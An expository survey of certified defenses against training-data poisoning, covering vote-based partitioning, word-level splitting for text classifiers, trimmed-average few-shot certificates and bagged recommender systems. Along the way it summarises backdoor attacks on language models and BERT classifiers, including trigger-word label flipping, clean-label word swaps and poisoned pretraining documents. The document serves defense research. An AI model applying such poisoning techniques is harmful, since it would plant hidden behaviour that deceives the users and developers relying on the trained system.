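# Certified defenses against data poisoning for reinforcement learning, recommender systems and language models

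## How voting among separately trained models certifies a prediction

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds, removes or alters training examples to change how the trained model behaves. One common aim is a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose, so ordinary testing tends to miss it. A certified defense is a way of training and querying a model that makes it possible to prove that no attack on up to a stated number of training examples can change a given output. This proof is called a certificate. Researchers built the best-known certified defense for classifiers, which return one label per input, and have since adapted it to recommender systems, reinforcement learning (where a program learns to choose actions that earn reward) and language models.

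Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, showed that an attacker may need very few poisoned documents. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included such documents. Each one contained up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by a trigger string and several hundred random tokens (the word fragments from which language models build text). The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, every model learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, and they worked even though it was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. It therefore makes more sense to measure this attack in documents than in percentages,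 as certificates do.

Attackers can evade filters that try to remove poisoned examples from the training data. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks that get past a broad range of such filters, and by adding 3% poisoned data they raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%. Some newer filters compare the training data with a small set of examples verified as clean. According to *SAGE* (2026), five defenses of this type collapse even when poison makes up less than 1% of that trusted set. According to *TraceGuard* (2026), filters for image and text pairs are also vulnerable because they judge each pair separately, while the damage comes from many pairs acting together, each of which can look clean.

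Koh and colleagues also found that the filters stopped many older attacks, which had been designed without a defense in mind. But testing a filter against known attacks tells a defender fairly little about how it will handle the next one, and Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) describe a cat-and-mouse game in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*. A proof also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, provided they stay within the stated size. Some proofs of this kind rely on noise added during training (differential privacy), but the best-known ones rely on voting.

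### Deep Partition Aggregation

Most later work starts from a construction that *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposed for image classifiers. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) still calls partition-based voting the state of the art among certifiable defenses against general poisoning.

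Before training, a hash function (a fixed rule that turns a piece of data into a whole number) sorts the examples into disjoint parts, or shards. With 50 shards, an example's shard is the remainder when its hash is divided by 50. For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values as the hash. An example's shard must depend only on the example itself. If the first thousand lines of a file went to one shard, the next thousand to another, and so on, an attacker who inserted one line at the top would push one example across every boundary and so alter every shard. With the hash, the same insertion alters only one shard.

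The defender then trains one base model on each shard. Training must be deterministic, so that the same shard always yields the same model. Otherwise, a base model might change its vote even if its data stayed the same, and one insertion could change any number of votes. Neural network training isn't deterministic by default, because it uses random numbers and depends on the order of the data. Levine and Feizi therefore sorted the examples within each shard and set the random seed from the shard's number.

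Every base model labels the input, and the label with the most votes becomes the prediction. Ties go to the label with the smallest index number, so the votes alone determine the prediction.

All of this applies beyond images. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem for any collection of items that an attacker might poison. The items need not be statistically independent, and the hash may also use data that the defender knows to be clean. In the paper's graphs, for example, the shard of a link depends on the trusted features of the two nodes it joins. The only requirement is that no item open to attack can influence which shard another such item is assigned to.

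### The margin condition

Let V1 be the number of votes for the winning label and V2 the number for the runner-up. An attacker who inserts or deletes k examples alters at most k shards. Every other shard has the same contents as before, hence the same base model and the same vote. For the altered shards the proof assumes the worst, namely that one example is enough to give the attacker full control of the vote. The most damaging use of that control is to take a vote from the winner and hand it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After k such moves the winner has at least V1 − k votes and the runner-up at most V2 + k. The winner is still ahead if V1 − k > V2 + k, and since votes are whole numbers this is the same as

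V1 − V2 ≥ 2k + 1.

Any third label started with no more votes than the runner-up, so the condition rules it out too.

If base models trained on 50 separate shards cast 31, 12 and 7 votes for three labels, the vote margin is 31 − 12 = 19, and 19 ≥ 2k + 1 holds up to k = 9. An attacker who controlled nine shards could move nine votes from the first label to the second, but the first would still win 22 to 21. With ten shards, the attacker could make the second label win 22 to 21. The certified radius, the largest attack that the certificate covers, is therefore 9.

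Ties matter only when the margin is even. If the split were 32, 12 and 6, the margin would be 20, and ten captured shards would produce a tie at 22. The radius is 10 if the original winner has the smaller index, because it then wins the tie, and 9 otherwise. The theorem of Levine and Feizi includes this refinement, while the condition with 2k + 1 is safe however ties are broken.

The margin can never exceed the number of shards, so the radius can never exceed half that number. Using more shards raises this limit but leaves each base model less data to learn from. The figures below come from Levine and Feizi, for MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs). The median radius is the largest attack size at which at least half of the test images are both correctly labelled and certified.

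| Dataset | Shards | Accuracy of one base model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |

On the easy digits, the vote is accurate even though the base models are wrong half the time. On the photographs, going from 50 shards to 250 lowers the median certified radius, because the weaker models disagree more and the vote margins shrink faster than the maximum possible radius grows. At 1,000 shards, the vote is right on fewer than half of the images, so there is no median radius to report.

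Levine and Feizi certify each image separately, letting the attacker use the whole budget on each one. Fooling different images may take different poison, so a median radius of 9 also doesn't mean that one attack with ten insertions would fool the model on half of the test set. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead computes a collective certificate, which bounds how many predictions a single attack can change.

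Certifying an answer against the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used would take about 500 shards even if every base model agreed, and each model would train on only a five-hundredth of the text. With 50 shards, the hash would put about five poisoned documents in each, so nearly every shard would contain some and no answer could be certified. Five documents might well fail to plant the backdoor, since a hundred failed in the original experiment, but the certificate counts every shard with a poisoned document as lost.

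Mohgaonkar and colleagues avoid that assumption when the attacker can only change labels. They calculate how many label changes it takes to move each base model's vote to each other class, then search for the smallest combination of changes that overturns the ensemble's prediction. On CIFAR-10, using this information with ten shards raised the median number of certified label changes by up to 26.5% over 1,000 shards without it. Their main results concern idealised networks of infinite width, for which the calculation is exact, so it is too early to expect the same gain from a language model. The results do suggest that the drawbacks of certification come partly from how little the standard proof assumes about the base models.

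### What papers count as one change

Levine and Feizi measure the size of an attack, and so the certified radius, by the symmetric difference, which is the number of examples that are in one dataset but not the other. Inserting or deleting an example counts as one change and affects one shard. Replacing an example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version and adds a new one. It can also affect two shards, since the hash usually sends the new version to a different shard. A radius of 9 therefore covers nine insertions, four replacements, or three insertions and three replacements together.

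In *COPA*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) count the same way for reinforcement learning, but each item is a whole trajectory, the recorded episode of states, actions and rewards. Jia and colleagues count a modified example as one change, so their figure for 100 poisoned examples covers 100 replacements. A certificate in Levine and Feizi's units would have to reach 200 to cover the same replacements, because they count each replacement as two changes.

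If the hash ignores the label, an example with a false label stays in its old shard, so each changed label affects only one shard. Levine and Feizi have a variant for attacks that change only labels. It lets every base model also learn from all the images without their labels, since the attacker cannot alter the images. With 1,000 shards on CIFAR-10, this variant has a median radius of 392 and an accuracy of 89.02%. Levine and Feizi also report a median radius of 9 on CIFAR-10, and most of the difference comes from what the attacker is allowed to do.

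### Bagging

The subsets can also overlap. Bagging, an older ensemble technique, trains each base model on a random subset drawn with replacement, so one poisoned example may appear in several subsets and affect several votes. Jia and colleagues proved that this vote can be certified too. If an attacker modifies r of n examples, a random subset of s examples contains at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − r/n)^s. Apart from a tiny rounding term, the attacker can't change the winning label if its lead over the runner-up, as a share of the votes, exceeds twice that probability. This is the same margin condition as before, but with probabilities instead of counts. For MNIST, with r = 100 and s = 100, the probability is about 15%, so a lead of about 31 percentage points is enough. Jia and colleagues report that 91.1% of the test digits were correct and certified at that setting. Training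 on every possible subset is infeasible, so they estimated the vote shares from 1,000 base models. The guarantee therefore holds with a stated confidence, 99.9% by default, whereas the guarantee from disjoint shards is certain. However, bagging doesn't require training to be deterministic, as disjoint shards do.

Disjoint shards expose only slightly more base models to poison than random subsets do. In a case Levine and Feizi worked through, with 60,000 examples, 50 labels per base model and 200 false labels, random subsets would expose 15.4% of the base models and disjoint shards at most 16.7%. Later designs combine features of both. Chen and colleagues keep the overlapping subsets of bagging but choose them with a hash, which limits how many base models any one example can affect. In *Improved Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, the defender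 splits the data into small disjoint pieces and builds larger, overlapping training sets from copies of them.

### When the data may already contain poison

So far the defender has counted votes on clean data and asked what a later attack could do. In practice, the data may already be poisoned when the defender receives them. A certificate computed on poisoned data is still valid, because the theorem applies to any two training sets, regardless of which one is clean. If the two differ by no more than the radius computed on either, both give the same output.

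Suppose the data behind the split of 31, 12 and 7 already contained up to nine inserted examples. Removing them would alter at most nine shards, so at worst the count would be 22 to 21, and the clean data would have produced the same label. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) also stress in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that the method does not assume a clean training set.

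The defender has to assume a size for the attack, since the vote cannot reveal it. An attacker who had poisoned 40 of the 50 shards could produce a vote of 40 to 10 for the wrong label. The certified radius would then be at least 14, and it would be correct, because 14 further insertions or deletions would not change the wrong label. A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the label is right when the data is clean, since a model trained on clean data can still make a mistake by a wide margin.

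The theorem compares two training sets on the same input. If that input contains a backdoor trigger, a sufficient vote margin means that a model trained on clean data would have given the same answer to the same words, trigger included. The answer could still change if the trigger were removed, because clean models also react to strange words in the input.

### What the proof needs from the output

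The vote-counting argument works for any output on which base models can vote, but the usefulness of the resulting guarantee depends on three features of classification. First, there are few possible labels, so even mediocre base models concentrate their votes on one and leave a margin. Second, classification involves a single decision, so every base model sees the same input whatever the attacker has done. Third, each input has one right answer, so the defender wants the output to stay unchanged.

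In reinforcement learning, each action affects the situation the agent faces next, so a single changed vote can alter the rest of an episode. Wu and colleagues therefore certify a lower bound on total reward as well as individual actions. A recommender system returns a ranked list from a large catalogue, and several different lists may suit the same user. An attack that puts one bad item in last place therefore changes the list without ruining it. Free text combines these three difficulties. Ghitu and Wicker consider about 50,000 possible tokens at each of some 100 positions, every token depends on the ones before it, and two harmless answers may differ from the first word on. They therefore distinguish stability (no token changes) from validity (the attacker cannot cause a specified harmful output).

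## Text classifiers: splitting by document and splitting by word

A text classifier returns one label per input, such as "spam" or "not spam", so the vote and the margin condition carry over. The defender usually fine-tunes one copy of a pretrained encoder on each shard. A pretrained encoder is a network that has already learned from a large general collection of text how to turn text into numbers. Most of the experiments below use BERT, an encoder with about 110 million parameters. Text is also easier to divide than photographs because the same words recur across documents, so the defender can split the data either by document or by word.

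### Splitting by document

The usual way to plant a backdoor in a text classifier is label flipping. For example, to have every review containing the rare word "cf" classified as positive, an attacker inserts "cf" into some negative reviews and relabels them as positive. In *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, Gupta and Krishna (2023) report that fewer than 300 such examples made the trigger work every time on SST-2, a collection of short texts labelled by sentiment. However, anyone who checks the labels may spot the false ones. In a clean-label attack, the attacker inserts the trigger only into reviews that are already positive and leaves the labels unchanged. That took close to 3,000 examples, presumably because the other words in these reviews already predict the positive label, so training does little to make the model rely on the trigger.

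Gupta and Krishna found a clean-label attack that needs as little as a fifth of the poisoned examples required by the simple clean-label attack. Before inserting the trigger, the attacker runs a program that swaps words in a positive review until a separate classifier classifies it as negative. In one of their examples, replacing "extravagant" with "extreme" was enough. The positive label is still correct, but the model treats the review much like a negative one whose label has been flipped.

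They then tested several defenses, including Levine and Feizi's partition and aggregation and a variant they developed themselves, Soft-DPA. In Soft-DPA, the defender trains one base model per shard as usual, then has every base model label the whole training set. The votes on each document become a soft label, such as 80% positive and 20% negative. The defender then trains one final model on all the documents with these soft labels. Only the final model answers queries, so the defender doesn't have to run every base model on every input.

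The table gives their results against the new clean-label attack. Besides SST-2, they used a set of Enron emails for spam detection and MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Attack success is the share of test texts outside the attacker's target class that the model assigns to that class when they contain the trigger.

| Defense (shards for SST-2 / MNLI / Enron) | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 attack success | MNLI accuracy | MNLI attack success | Enron accuracy | Enron attack success |
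|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 100.0% | 84.3% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Vote (5 / 2 / 5) | 93.5% | 77.1% | 82.3% | 52.7% | 96.9% | 62.5% |
| Vote (100 / 20 / 100) | 87.9% | 16.9% | 78.3% | 10.7% | 95.9% | 12.6% |
| Soft-DPA (5 / 2 / 5) | 94.3% | 83.7% | 83.8% | 81.2% | 97.9% | 67.4% |
| Soft-DPA (100 / 20 / 100) | 88.1% | 13.3% | 79.6% | 10.4% | 96.2% | 11.3% |

With many shards, both methods stop most of the attack but lower accuracy by three to eight percentage points. The remaining successes may have little to do with the trigger. A model with 88% accuracy on SST-2 misclassifies 12% of ordinary texts, and any text from outside the target class that it would have misclassified anyway still counts as an attack success. On one dataset, MNLI, a simpler defense came close to these results. Translating the training data into French and back before training reduced attack success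 to 11.4% and kept accuracy at 83.2%.

These results are empirical, and Gupta and Krishna report no certified radius. A certificate for the plain vote would not have covered these attacks, which plant hundreds of documents, because even a unanimous vote across 100 shards certifies at most 49 changes. The vote still resisted the attacks in practice because each shard received only a few of the planted documents, apparently too few to create the backdoor in most base models. The certificate doesn't apply to Soft-DPA, because its final model trains on every document, including the poisoned ones, and answers without a vote.

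Training is the most time-consuming part. On SST-2, a single model took 1.5 hours to train, compared with 8.3 hours for five shards, 11.5 for ten and 13.2 for twenty, although the shards together contain no more text than the original training set. The strongest protection in the table needed 100 shards. Each of the 100 base models for SST-2 was trained on only about 600 short texts, yet the vote was right 88% of the time. Pretraining probably explains most of this accuracy, because the encoder has already learned a good deal about English before it is trained on a shard.

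### Splitting by word

Splitting by document works best against attackers who can poison only a few documents, but backdoor attacks on text often poison many more. The HSOL dataset has 5,823 short training texts labelled as normal or toxic. Poisoning 1% of them means changing 58 texts, and a certificate against 58 changes requires at least 117 shards, which leaves about 50 texts to train each base model. For AG's News, which has 108,000 articles on four topics, 1% is 1,080 articles, which requires at least 2,161 shards.

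*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) proposed splitting each document by word instead, so that each word can reach only one base model. A backdoor attack may poison thousands of documents, but it usually hides the same few words in all of them. A short trigger can therefore reach only a few base models, however many documents contain it.

The defender chooses how many groups to use and hashes each word to one of them. The hash depends only on the word, so "film" goes to the same group in every document. This splits each document into one sub-document per group, which contains the document's words from that group and keeps the document's label. The defender sorts the words in each sub-document by a fixed rule, such as their identification numbers in BERT's vocabulary, so their original order no longer matters. The defender then trains one base model on each group's sub-documents, again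 with a fixed random seed. To classify a new text, the defender splits it in the same way, gives each base model the words from its group and takes a majority vote.

Suppose an attacker inserts the trigger word "actually" into the positive review "the film is full of charm". With three groups, an invented hash and alphabetical order inside each group, the result could look like this:

| Group | Words without the trigger | Words with the trigger |
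|---|---|---|
| 1 | film of | film of |
| 2 | charm the | actually charm the |
| 3 | full is | full is |

Only group 2 changes. Even if the attacker inserted "actually" into every positive review in the training set, the base models for groups 1 and 3 would train on the same data as before.

The proof applies the margin condition to words instead of training examples. A trigger made of t distinct words alters at most t groups and so changes at most t votes. The label therefore cannot change if V1 − V2 ≥ 2t + 1.

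With seven groups and a vote of 6 to 1, the margin is 5, so the prediction is certified against triggers of up to two words. Switching two votes to the other label would leave the original label ahead by 4 to 3, while switching three would reverse the result. Even a unanimous vote certifies against triggers of only one word with three groups, three words with seven and four words with nine.

The certified radius now counts the distinct words the attacker uses across the whole dataset. Inserting "cf" five times into one text counts as one word, but inserting "cf" into some texts and "mn" into others counts as two. The attacker may also rearrange the words of a text, because the defender sorts them. This matters because some attacks use a sentence structure as the trigger, such as an opening clause that begins with "when". The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites texts with a large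 and varied vocabulary, since the changed words could reach every group.

Unlike partition by document, TextGuard also covers the effect of a trigger in the test input. It puts a trigger word in the same group in the test text as in the training texts. A large enough margin therefore proves that the predicted label is the same whether the trigger is in both the training texts and the test input or in neither.

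### False labels and certified accuracy

False labels are harder to contain because every sub-document inherits its document's label, so a single mislabeled document puts a false label into every group. For attacks that flip labels, Pei and colleagues therefore compare the poisoned training set with one that has the false labels but not the trigger words. The certificate then shows that the trigger adds nothing to the attack, but it does not show how much damage the false labels do by themselves.

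The results on HSOL with seven groups show how large that damage can be. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the vote labels correctly and the certificate covers for a trigger of the stated length. In the last three rows, the attacker poisons texts of both classes and gives them all the target label.

| Attack | No trigger words | One word | Two words | Three words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
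| Correct labels, any number of poisoned texts | 82.93% | 64.17% | 40.02% | 15.30% |
| False labels allowed, 10% of texts poisoned | 76.09% | 56.20% | 32.21% | 12.32% |
| False labels allowed, 20% of texts poisoned | 51.45% | 35.43% | 21.42% | 8.21% |
| False labels allowed, 30% of texts poisoned | 38.97% | 22.46% | 11.84% | 3.54% |

An undefended model did far worse under attack, with a single trigger word reducing its accuracy from 96.94% to 0.08% when 10% of the training texts were poisoned. However, the certificate cannot prevent poisoning from reducing accuracy on texts without trigger words. The first column of the table shows this accuracy falling by about half as the share of poisoned texts grows from 10% to 30%. Pei and colleagues also chose at random which texts to give false labels. An attacker who chose them more carefully might do more damage without violating the theorem.

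These percentages come only from test texts outside the attacker's target class, because those are the texts a backdoor is meant to make the model assign to that class. A useless classifier that never predicted the target class would score 100%, so the figures mean little without the accuracy on the target class. In HSOL, the target class was "toxic", so the table covers normal texts that an attacker wants the model to flag. An attacker trying to get abusive posts past a moderation filter would instead want toxic texts classified as normal.

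The comparison with splitting by document is clearer. Pei and colleagues used the best number of base models for each method and computed certified accuracy against a one-word trigger, again allowing false labels.

| Method | Texts poisoned | SST-2 | HSOL | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shards by document | 1% | 0% | 12.40% | 0% |
| Bagging | 1% | 0% | 5.23% | 0% |
| TextGuard | 1% | 39.04% | 62.32% | 75.89% |
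| Shards by document | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bagging | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TextGuard | 10% | 36.18% | 60.06% | 74.98% |

TextGuard needed three base models here, while sharding by document used 200 for the two smaller datasets and 3,000 for AG's News. On AG's News, TextGuard took 18 minutes of computing time, compared with about seven hours for sharding by document. The comparison favours TextGuard in one respect, because it limits the attacker to one word. Sharding by document allows for an attacker who rewrites each poisoned document completely, so it would be the better choice against someone who can plant a few documents with arbitrary content.

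Pei and colleagues also raised the certified accuracy by computing a collective certificate for all the test texts together. A trigger reaches the same groups in every text, so they considered every possible choice of captured groups (21 choices for two words and seven groups), counted how many test texts would still be classified correctly under each, and reported the worst case. This raised the certified accuracy for two-word triggers from 33.25% to 40.02% in the first row of the HSOL table.

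### What the base models no longer see

Splitting a text by word makes it harder to classify even when nobody attacks. The phrase "not a bad journey at all" is praise, but a base model that receives "bad" without "not" has no evidence of the negation. SST-2 texts average about 19 words, so with seven groups each base model receives fewer than three words of a typical text, in sorted order. For HSOL, it receives about two. Adding groups allows the certificate to cover longer triggers but leaves each base model fewer words, much as adding shards leaves it fewer documents.

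Pei and colleagues also report accuracies on clean data for a second version of TextGuard that has no guarantee. It scores 89.29% on SST-2, 92.39% on HSOL and 91.80% on AG's News, each within about three points of an undefended model. In this version, the defender splits off only words that look like possible triggers, keeps the original word order and gives every base model the full test text. The certified version lacks these advantages, so its 82.93% on HSOL, from the first row of the earlier table, is probably a better guide to how much the guarantee lowers accuracy, although it covers only the normal texts.

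The uncertified version offers useful protection against known attacks. It reduced the success rate of one-word triggers on SST-2 from 100% to 15.68%. It was much less effective against an attack that uses a writing style as its trigger. That attack's success rate fell only from 77.41% to 67.87% on SST-2, though it fell from 88.70% to 42.45% on AG's News. The certificate wouldn't cover this attack either, because a style affects the choice of many words and no short list of trigger words can describe it.

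Pei and colleagues expect the method to work less well for tasks such as question answering, where context is essential. It suits sentiment and topic classification better because single words like "dull" or "stadium" often reveal the label. A base model given only every seventh word of a prompt seems unlikely to write a coherent sentence, and the later defenses for language models split the data by example instead.

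### Averaging distances instead of counting votes

Sharding makes little sense in few-shot classification, where the user has perhaps five labelled examples per class. A pretrained model turns each text or image into a list of numbers (a feature vector), and a new input gets the label of the class whose examples are closest to it. If closeness is measured with an ordinary average, one poisoned example in five can shift that average as far as the attacker likes.

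*FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) replaces the ordinary average with a trimmed one. For each class, the defender measures the distance from the new input to every labelled example in that class, discards an equal number of the smallest and largest distances, and averages the rest. The defender then predicts the class with the smallest trimmed average.

Suppose the distances to five examples of the winning class are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the distances to five examples of the runner-up class are 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. After the defender discards one distance at each end, the averages are 3 and 7. An attacker who can poison one example per class does best by turning the smallest distance in the winning class into a very large one. The defender then discards the very large distance and the 2, and averages 3, 4 and 5, which gives 4. In the runner-up class, the attacker turns the largest distance into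 a very small one, which lowers the average to 6. Since 4 is still less than 6, the label is certified against one poisoned example in each class. An attacker who can poison more examples than the defender discards at each end can move the average without limit, so the certificate requires a majority of each class to be clean.

The trimmed average takes into account how far ahead the leading class was, whereas a vote would use only which class came first. Wang and colleagues proved that their radius is the largest possible without further assumptions, meaning that with one more poisoned example, some attack produces a tie or a different label. They tested the method mainly on images, and also on 20 Newsgroups, a set of about 18,000 posts on 20 topics, with feature vectors from commercial models by Google and OpenAI. In both settings, it certified more than voting over shards, bagging or a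 vote among nearest neighbours.

FCert covers changes to the labelled examples but not a trigger in the new input. The more recent *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) covers both by adding random noise. The method trains on random subsets of the data, adds noise to the examples, their labels and the test input, and averages the resulting predictions. The defender can set separate limits on how many training examples the attacker changes, how far each one moves and how far the test input moves. This approach suits numerical inputs such as pixels, but it is less clear what a small movement means for a sentence. Pei and colleagues also point out that noise added to the numerical representation of words gives no guarantee against an attacker who inserts new words. Ghitu and Wicker mention a method by He and colleagues (2025)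 that randomizes the text itself, which is a different technique from voting over a partition.

### When the pretrained model is poisoned

The proof behind all of these defenses assumes that an attacker can influence a base model only through its shard or group. But the fine-tuned base models all start from the same encoder, so the proof does not cover an attacker who poisons that encoder. The image classifiers that Levine and Feizi trained on separate shards did not have this gap.

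Suppose someone planted a backdoor in that encoder, so that texts containing "cf" look positive to any model built on it. A defender who fine-tunes 50 copies on 50 clean shards may get 50 copies of the backdoor. All 50 models could then vote "positive" on a negative review containing "cf", giving a certified radius of at least 24, about as high as 50 shards allow. The certificate would be correct about the fine-tuning data, since no 24 insertions or deletions there could change the label. The wide margin would look reassuring, but the defender could not use the certificate to infer which label a clean encoder would have led to.

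TextGuard is less exposed to this attack. Its theorem holds for any training procedure, including one that starts from a poisoned encoder. In the certified version, "cf" reaches only one base model at test time, so adding it to a review can still change only one vote. The poisoned encoder might damage the other base models in other ways, and the theorem does not limit that damage. The uncertified version lacks this protection because every base model receives the full text.

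Gupta and Krishna caution that their results may not hold for attacks on the weights of pretrained models, and Pei and colleagues leave such attacks to future work. Wang and colleagues assume that the pretrained model comes from a trusted provider. They argue that known targeted attacks on pretraining data affect only a few chosen inputs, and that attacks that affect inputs in general would require controlling the whole pretraining dataset.

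That argument is weaker now than it was in 2024. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned pretraining documents to plant a backdoor that responds to a trigger rather than to a few chosen inputs. The backdoor made models write gibberish rather than pick a wrong label, and it might not survive fine-tuning into a classifier. Still, an honest provider can train on poisoned text without knowing it.

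For the same proof to cover the encoder, the defender would have to split the pretraining text too and pretrain a separate encoder on each shard. That would remove much of the benefit of a pretrained encoder, which comes from training on far more text than any one shard contains.

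## Recommender systems: how many recommended items survive fake users

A recommender system picks a few items for each user from a large catalogue of films, products or videos. Many systems learn from a matrix of ratings, with one row per user, one column per item and a zero wherever a user has not rated an item. They use patterns in these ratings to predict which new items each user would like, then recommend the top N, often ten.

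Anyone can open an account and rate things, so attackers poison recommender systems by registering fake users. In the simple attacks that *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) describes, each fake user rates the item the attacker wants to promote, along with some random or popular items. The usual defenses either filter out fake users and suspicious items or make the model more robust (*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, 2024), but neither kind comes with a proof.

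*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses voting to obtain a proof. The proof assumes an attacker who adds at most e fake users, knows every genuine rating and every detail of the algorithm, and can make each fake user rate the whole catalogue. On the smallest dataset tested, one fake user could add 1,682 ratings, or 1.7% of the genuine total. The proof counts each added user as one change and requires genuine users' ratings to stay unchanged, so it does not cover an attacker who takes over existing accounts.

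### Why a list needs a different guarantee

Certifying that all N recommended items stay the same would be very hard. If N is 10, for example, the items in tenth and eleventh place often have almost the same number of votes, so a tiny attack can swap them, usually with little harm to the user.

Jia and colleagues therefore certify how many items survive. The defender chooses a set of items for the user, and the final list is guaranteed to contain at least r of them, whatever ratings the e fake users give. The number r is called the certified intersection size.

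If the set is the list the user would have received without an attack, then r = 7 with N = 10 means at least seven of the ten original items remain. If the set instead contains the items the user actually likes, r gives a lower bound on the quality of the list. Suppose a user likes 25 items and r is 3. Then the user likes at least 30% of the ten recommendations (precision), and the list contains at least 12% of the items the user likes (recall). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is at least 17%.

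Average quality can stay the same while the lists change. In an example from *Robust Recommender System* (2023), one item changes in each of two users' lists, and one list improves as much as the other worsens. A certificate for the original list would reflect both changes, but it would not reflect the order of the items, so an attacker could move an item from tenth place to first without reducing r.

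### Voting over random groups of users

The defender draws many random groups of s users and trains a separate base recommender on each group's ratings, using any recommendation algorithm. Each base recommender votes for N' items for every user in its group, and each user's final list is the N items with the most votes. This is bagging, except that no user can appear twice in the same group.

Jia and colleagues illustrate the idea with four genuine users, five items and groups of two. A single recommender trained on everyone's ratings recommends item 1 to the third user, but adding one fake user changes this to item 2. With voting, two groups pair the third user with a genuine user, and both vote for item 1. Another group pairs the third user with the fake one and votes for item 2, so item 1 wins by two votes to one.

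With n genuine users, the probability that a random group contains no fake user is

C(n, s) / C(n + e, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s users from n. For 1,000 genuine users, ten fake users and groups of 20, this is about 0.82.

The remaining 18% of groups would be far too many if they could all vote against the same user. A base recommender serves only the users in its own group, so each genuine user receives votes from only about 2% of the groups. No item can therefore collect votes from more than 2% of them. But the same rule limits the attacker, because a poisoned group that does not contain the user casts no vote for that user either. The proof counts only the groups that contain both the user and at least one fake user. These make up about 0.34% of all groups, while 1.64% contain the user and no fake user. For every 100 clean votes, the attacker thus controls about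 21. In general, the number of poisoned votes per clean vote is

C(n + e − 1, s − 1) / C(n − 1, s − 1) − 1.

### The proof

The proof works by contraposition, assuming the guarantee fails and deriving a condition that the defender can rule out. Suppose that fewer than r items from the chosen set reach the final list. Then items from outside the set (outsiders) fill at least N − r + 1 places, and each has at least as many votes as the strongest item from the set that missed the list. That item has at least as many votes as the set's rth-ranked item, because at most r − 1 items from the set made the list. If the attacker does not have enough votes to lift N − r + 1 outsiders to the rth-ranked item's vote count, at least r items from the set must survive.

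Suppose the list has three places, each base recommender votes for one item, and the attacker controls 21 votes for every 100 clean ones, as above. The chosen set is the original list of A, B and C.

| Item | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean votes | 40 | 25 | 15 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

The attacker can remove C by giving D seven extra votes, which brings D level with it. To remove B as well, the attacker would have to bring both D and E up to 25 votes, which takes 17 for D and 19 for E, or 36 in all. The attacker has only 21, so r = 2. A method that considered one outsider at a time would certify only A, because it would count the same 21 votes once for D and again for E, putting both ahead of B.

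If each base recommender votes for several items, poisoning one lets the attacker vote for several items that would not otherwise be recommended. Each item can still receive only one vote from each base recommender.

As in bagging for classifiers, the defender has to estimate the vote shares from a sample of base models. Jia and colleagues usually trained 100,000. To allow for sampling error, the calculation uses a low estimate for every item in the chosen set and a high estimate for every other item. These estimates must hold for all users and items at once. With 943 users and 1,682 items, keeping the overall error probability to 0.1% means that each estimate must have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong. Every user's value of r is then correct with 99.9% confidence, but such strict estimates make r smaller.

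Jia and colleagues note that the calculation requires clean ratings. The theorem covers only users added to the rating matrix, while the certificate for disjoint shards covers deletions too. A platform that already has fake users could use the theorem to bound the effect of additional ones, but not to work out what its recommendation lists would be without the existing ones.

### Results on film ratings

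The experiments use two sets of film ratings. MovieLens-100k has about 100,000 ratings from 943 users, and MovieLens-1M has about a million from 6,040 users. Jia and colleagues trained on 75% of each user's ratings and counted a recommendation as correct if the film was among those the user rated in the remaining 25%. They tested two base algorithms, item-based recommendation (IR), which predicts a rating from the user's ratings of similar items, and Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), which learns directly to rank items.

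The table compares the vote with a single recommender trained on all the data, using lists of ten items and no attack. Each cell gives the single recommender's score first, then the vote's.

| Dataset | Base algorithm | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100k | IR | 33.1% → 33.3% | 17.6% → 17.8% | 19.4% → 19.6% |
| MovieLens-100k | BPR | 35.0% → 35.2% | 18.2% → 17.3% | 19.9% → 19.3% |
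| MovieLens-1M | IR | 27.0% → 26.3% | 10.4% → 10.4% | 12.8% → 12.6% |
| MovieLens-1M | BPR | 32.4% → 36.3% | 11.8% → 11.9% | 14.5% → 15.2% |

Voting barely reduces accuracy here, unlike with the image and text classifiers, and it improves BPR's precision on the larger dataset. These scores come from groups of 300 and 1,000 users, while the certificates mostly use groups of 200 and 500. This difference probably matters little, because Jia and colleagues found that accuracy without an attack was similar across group sizes.

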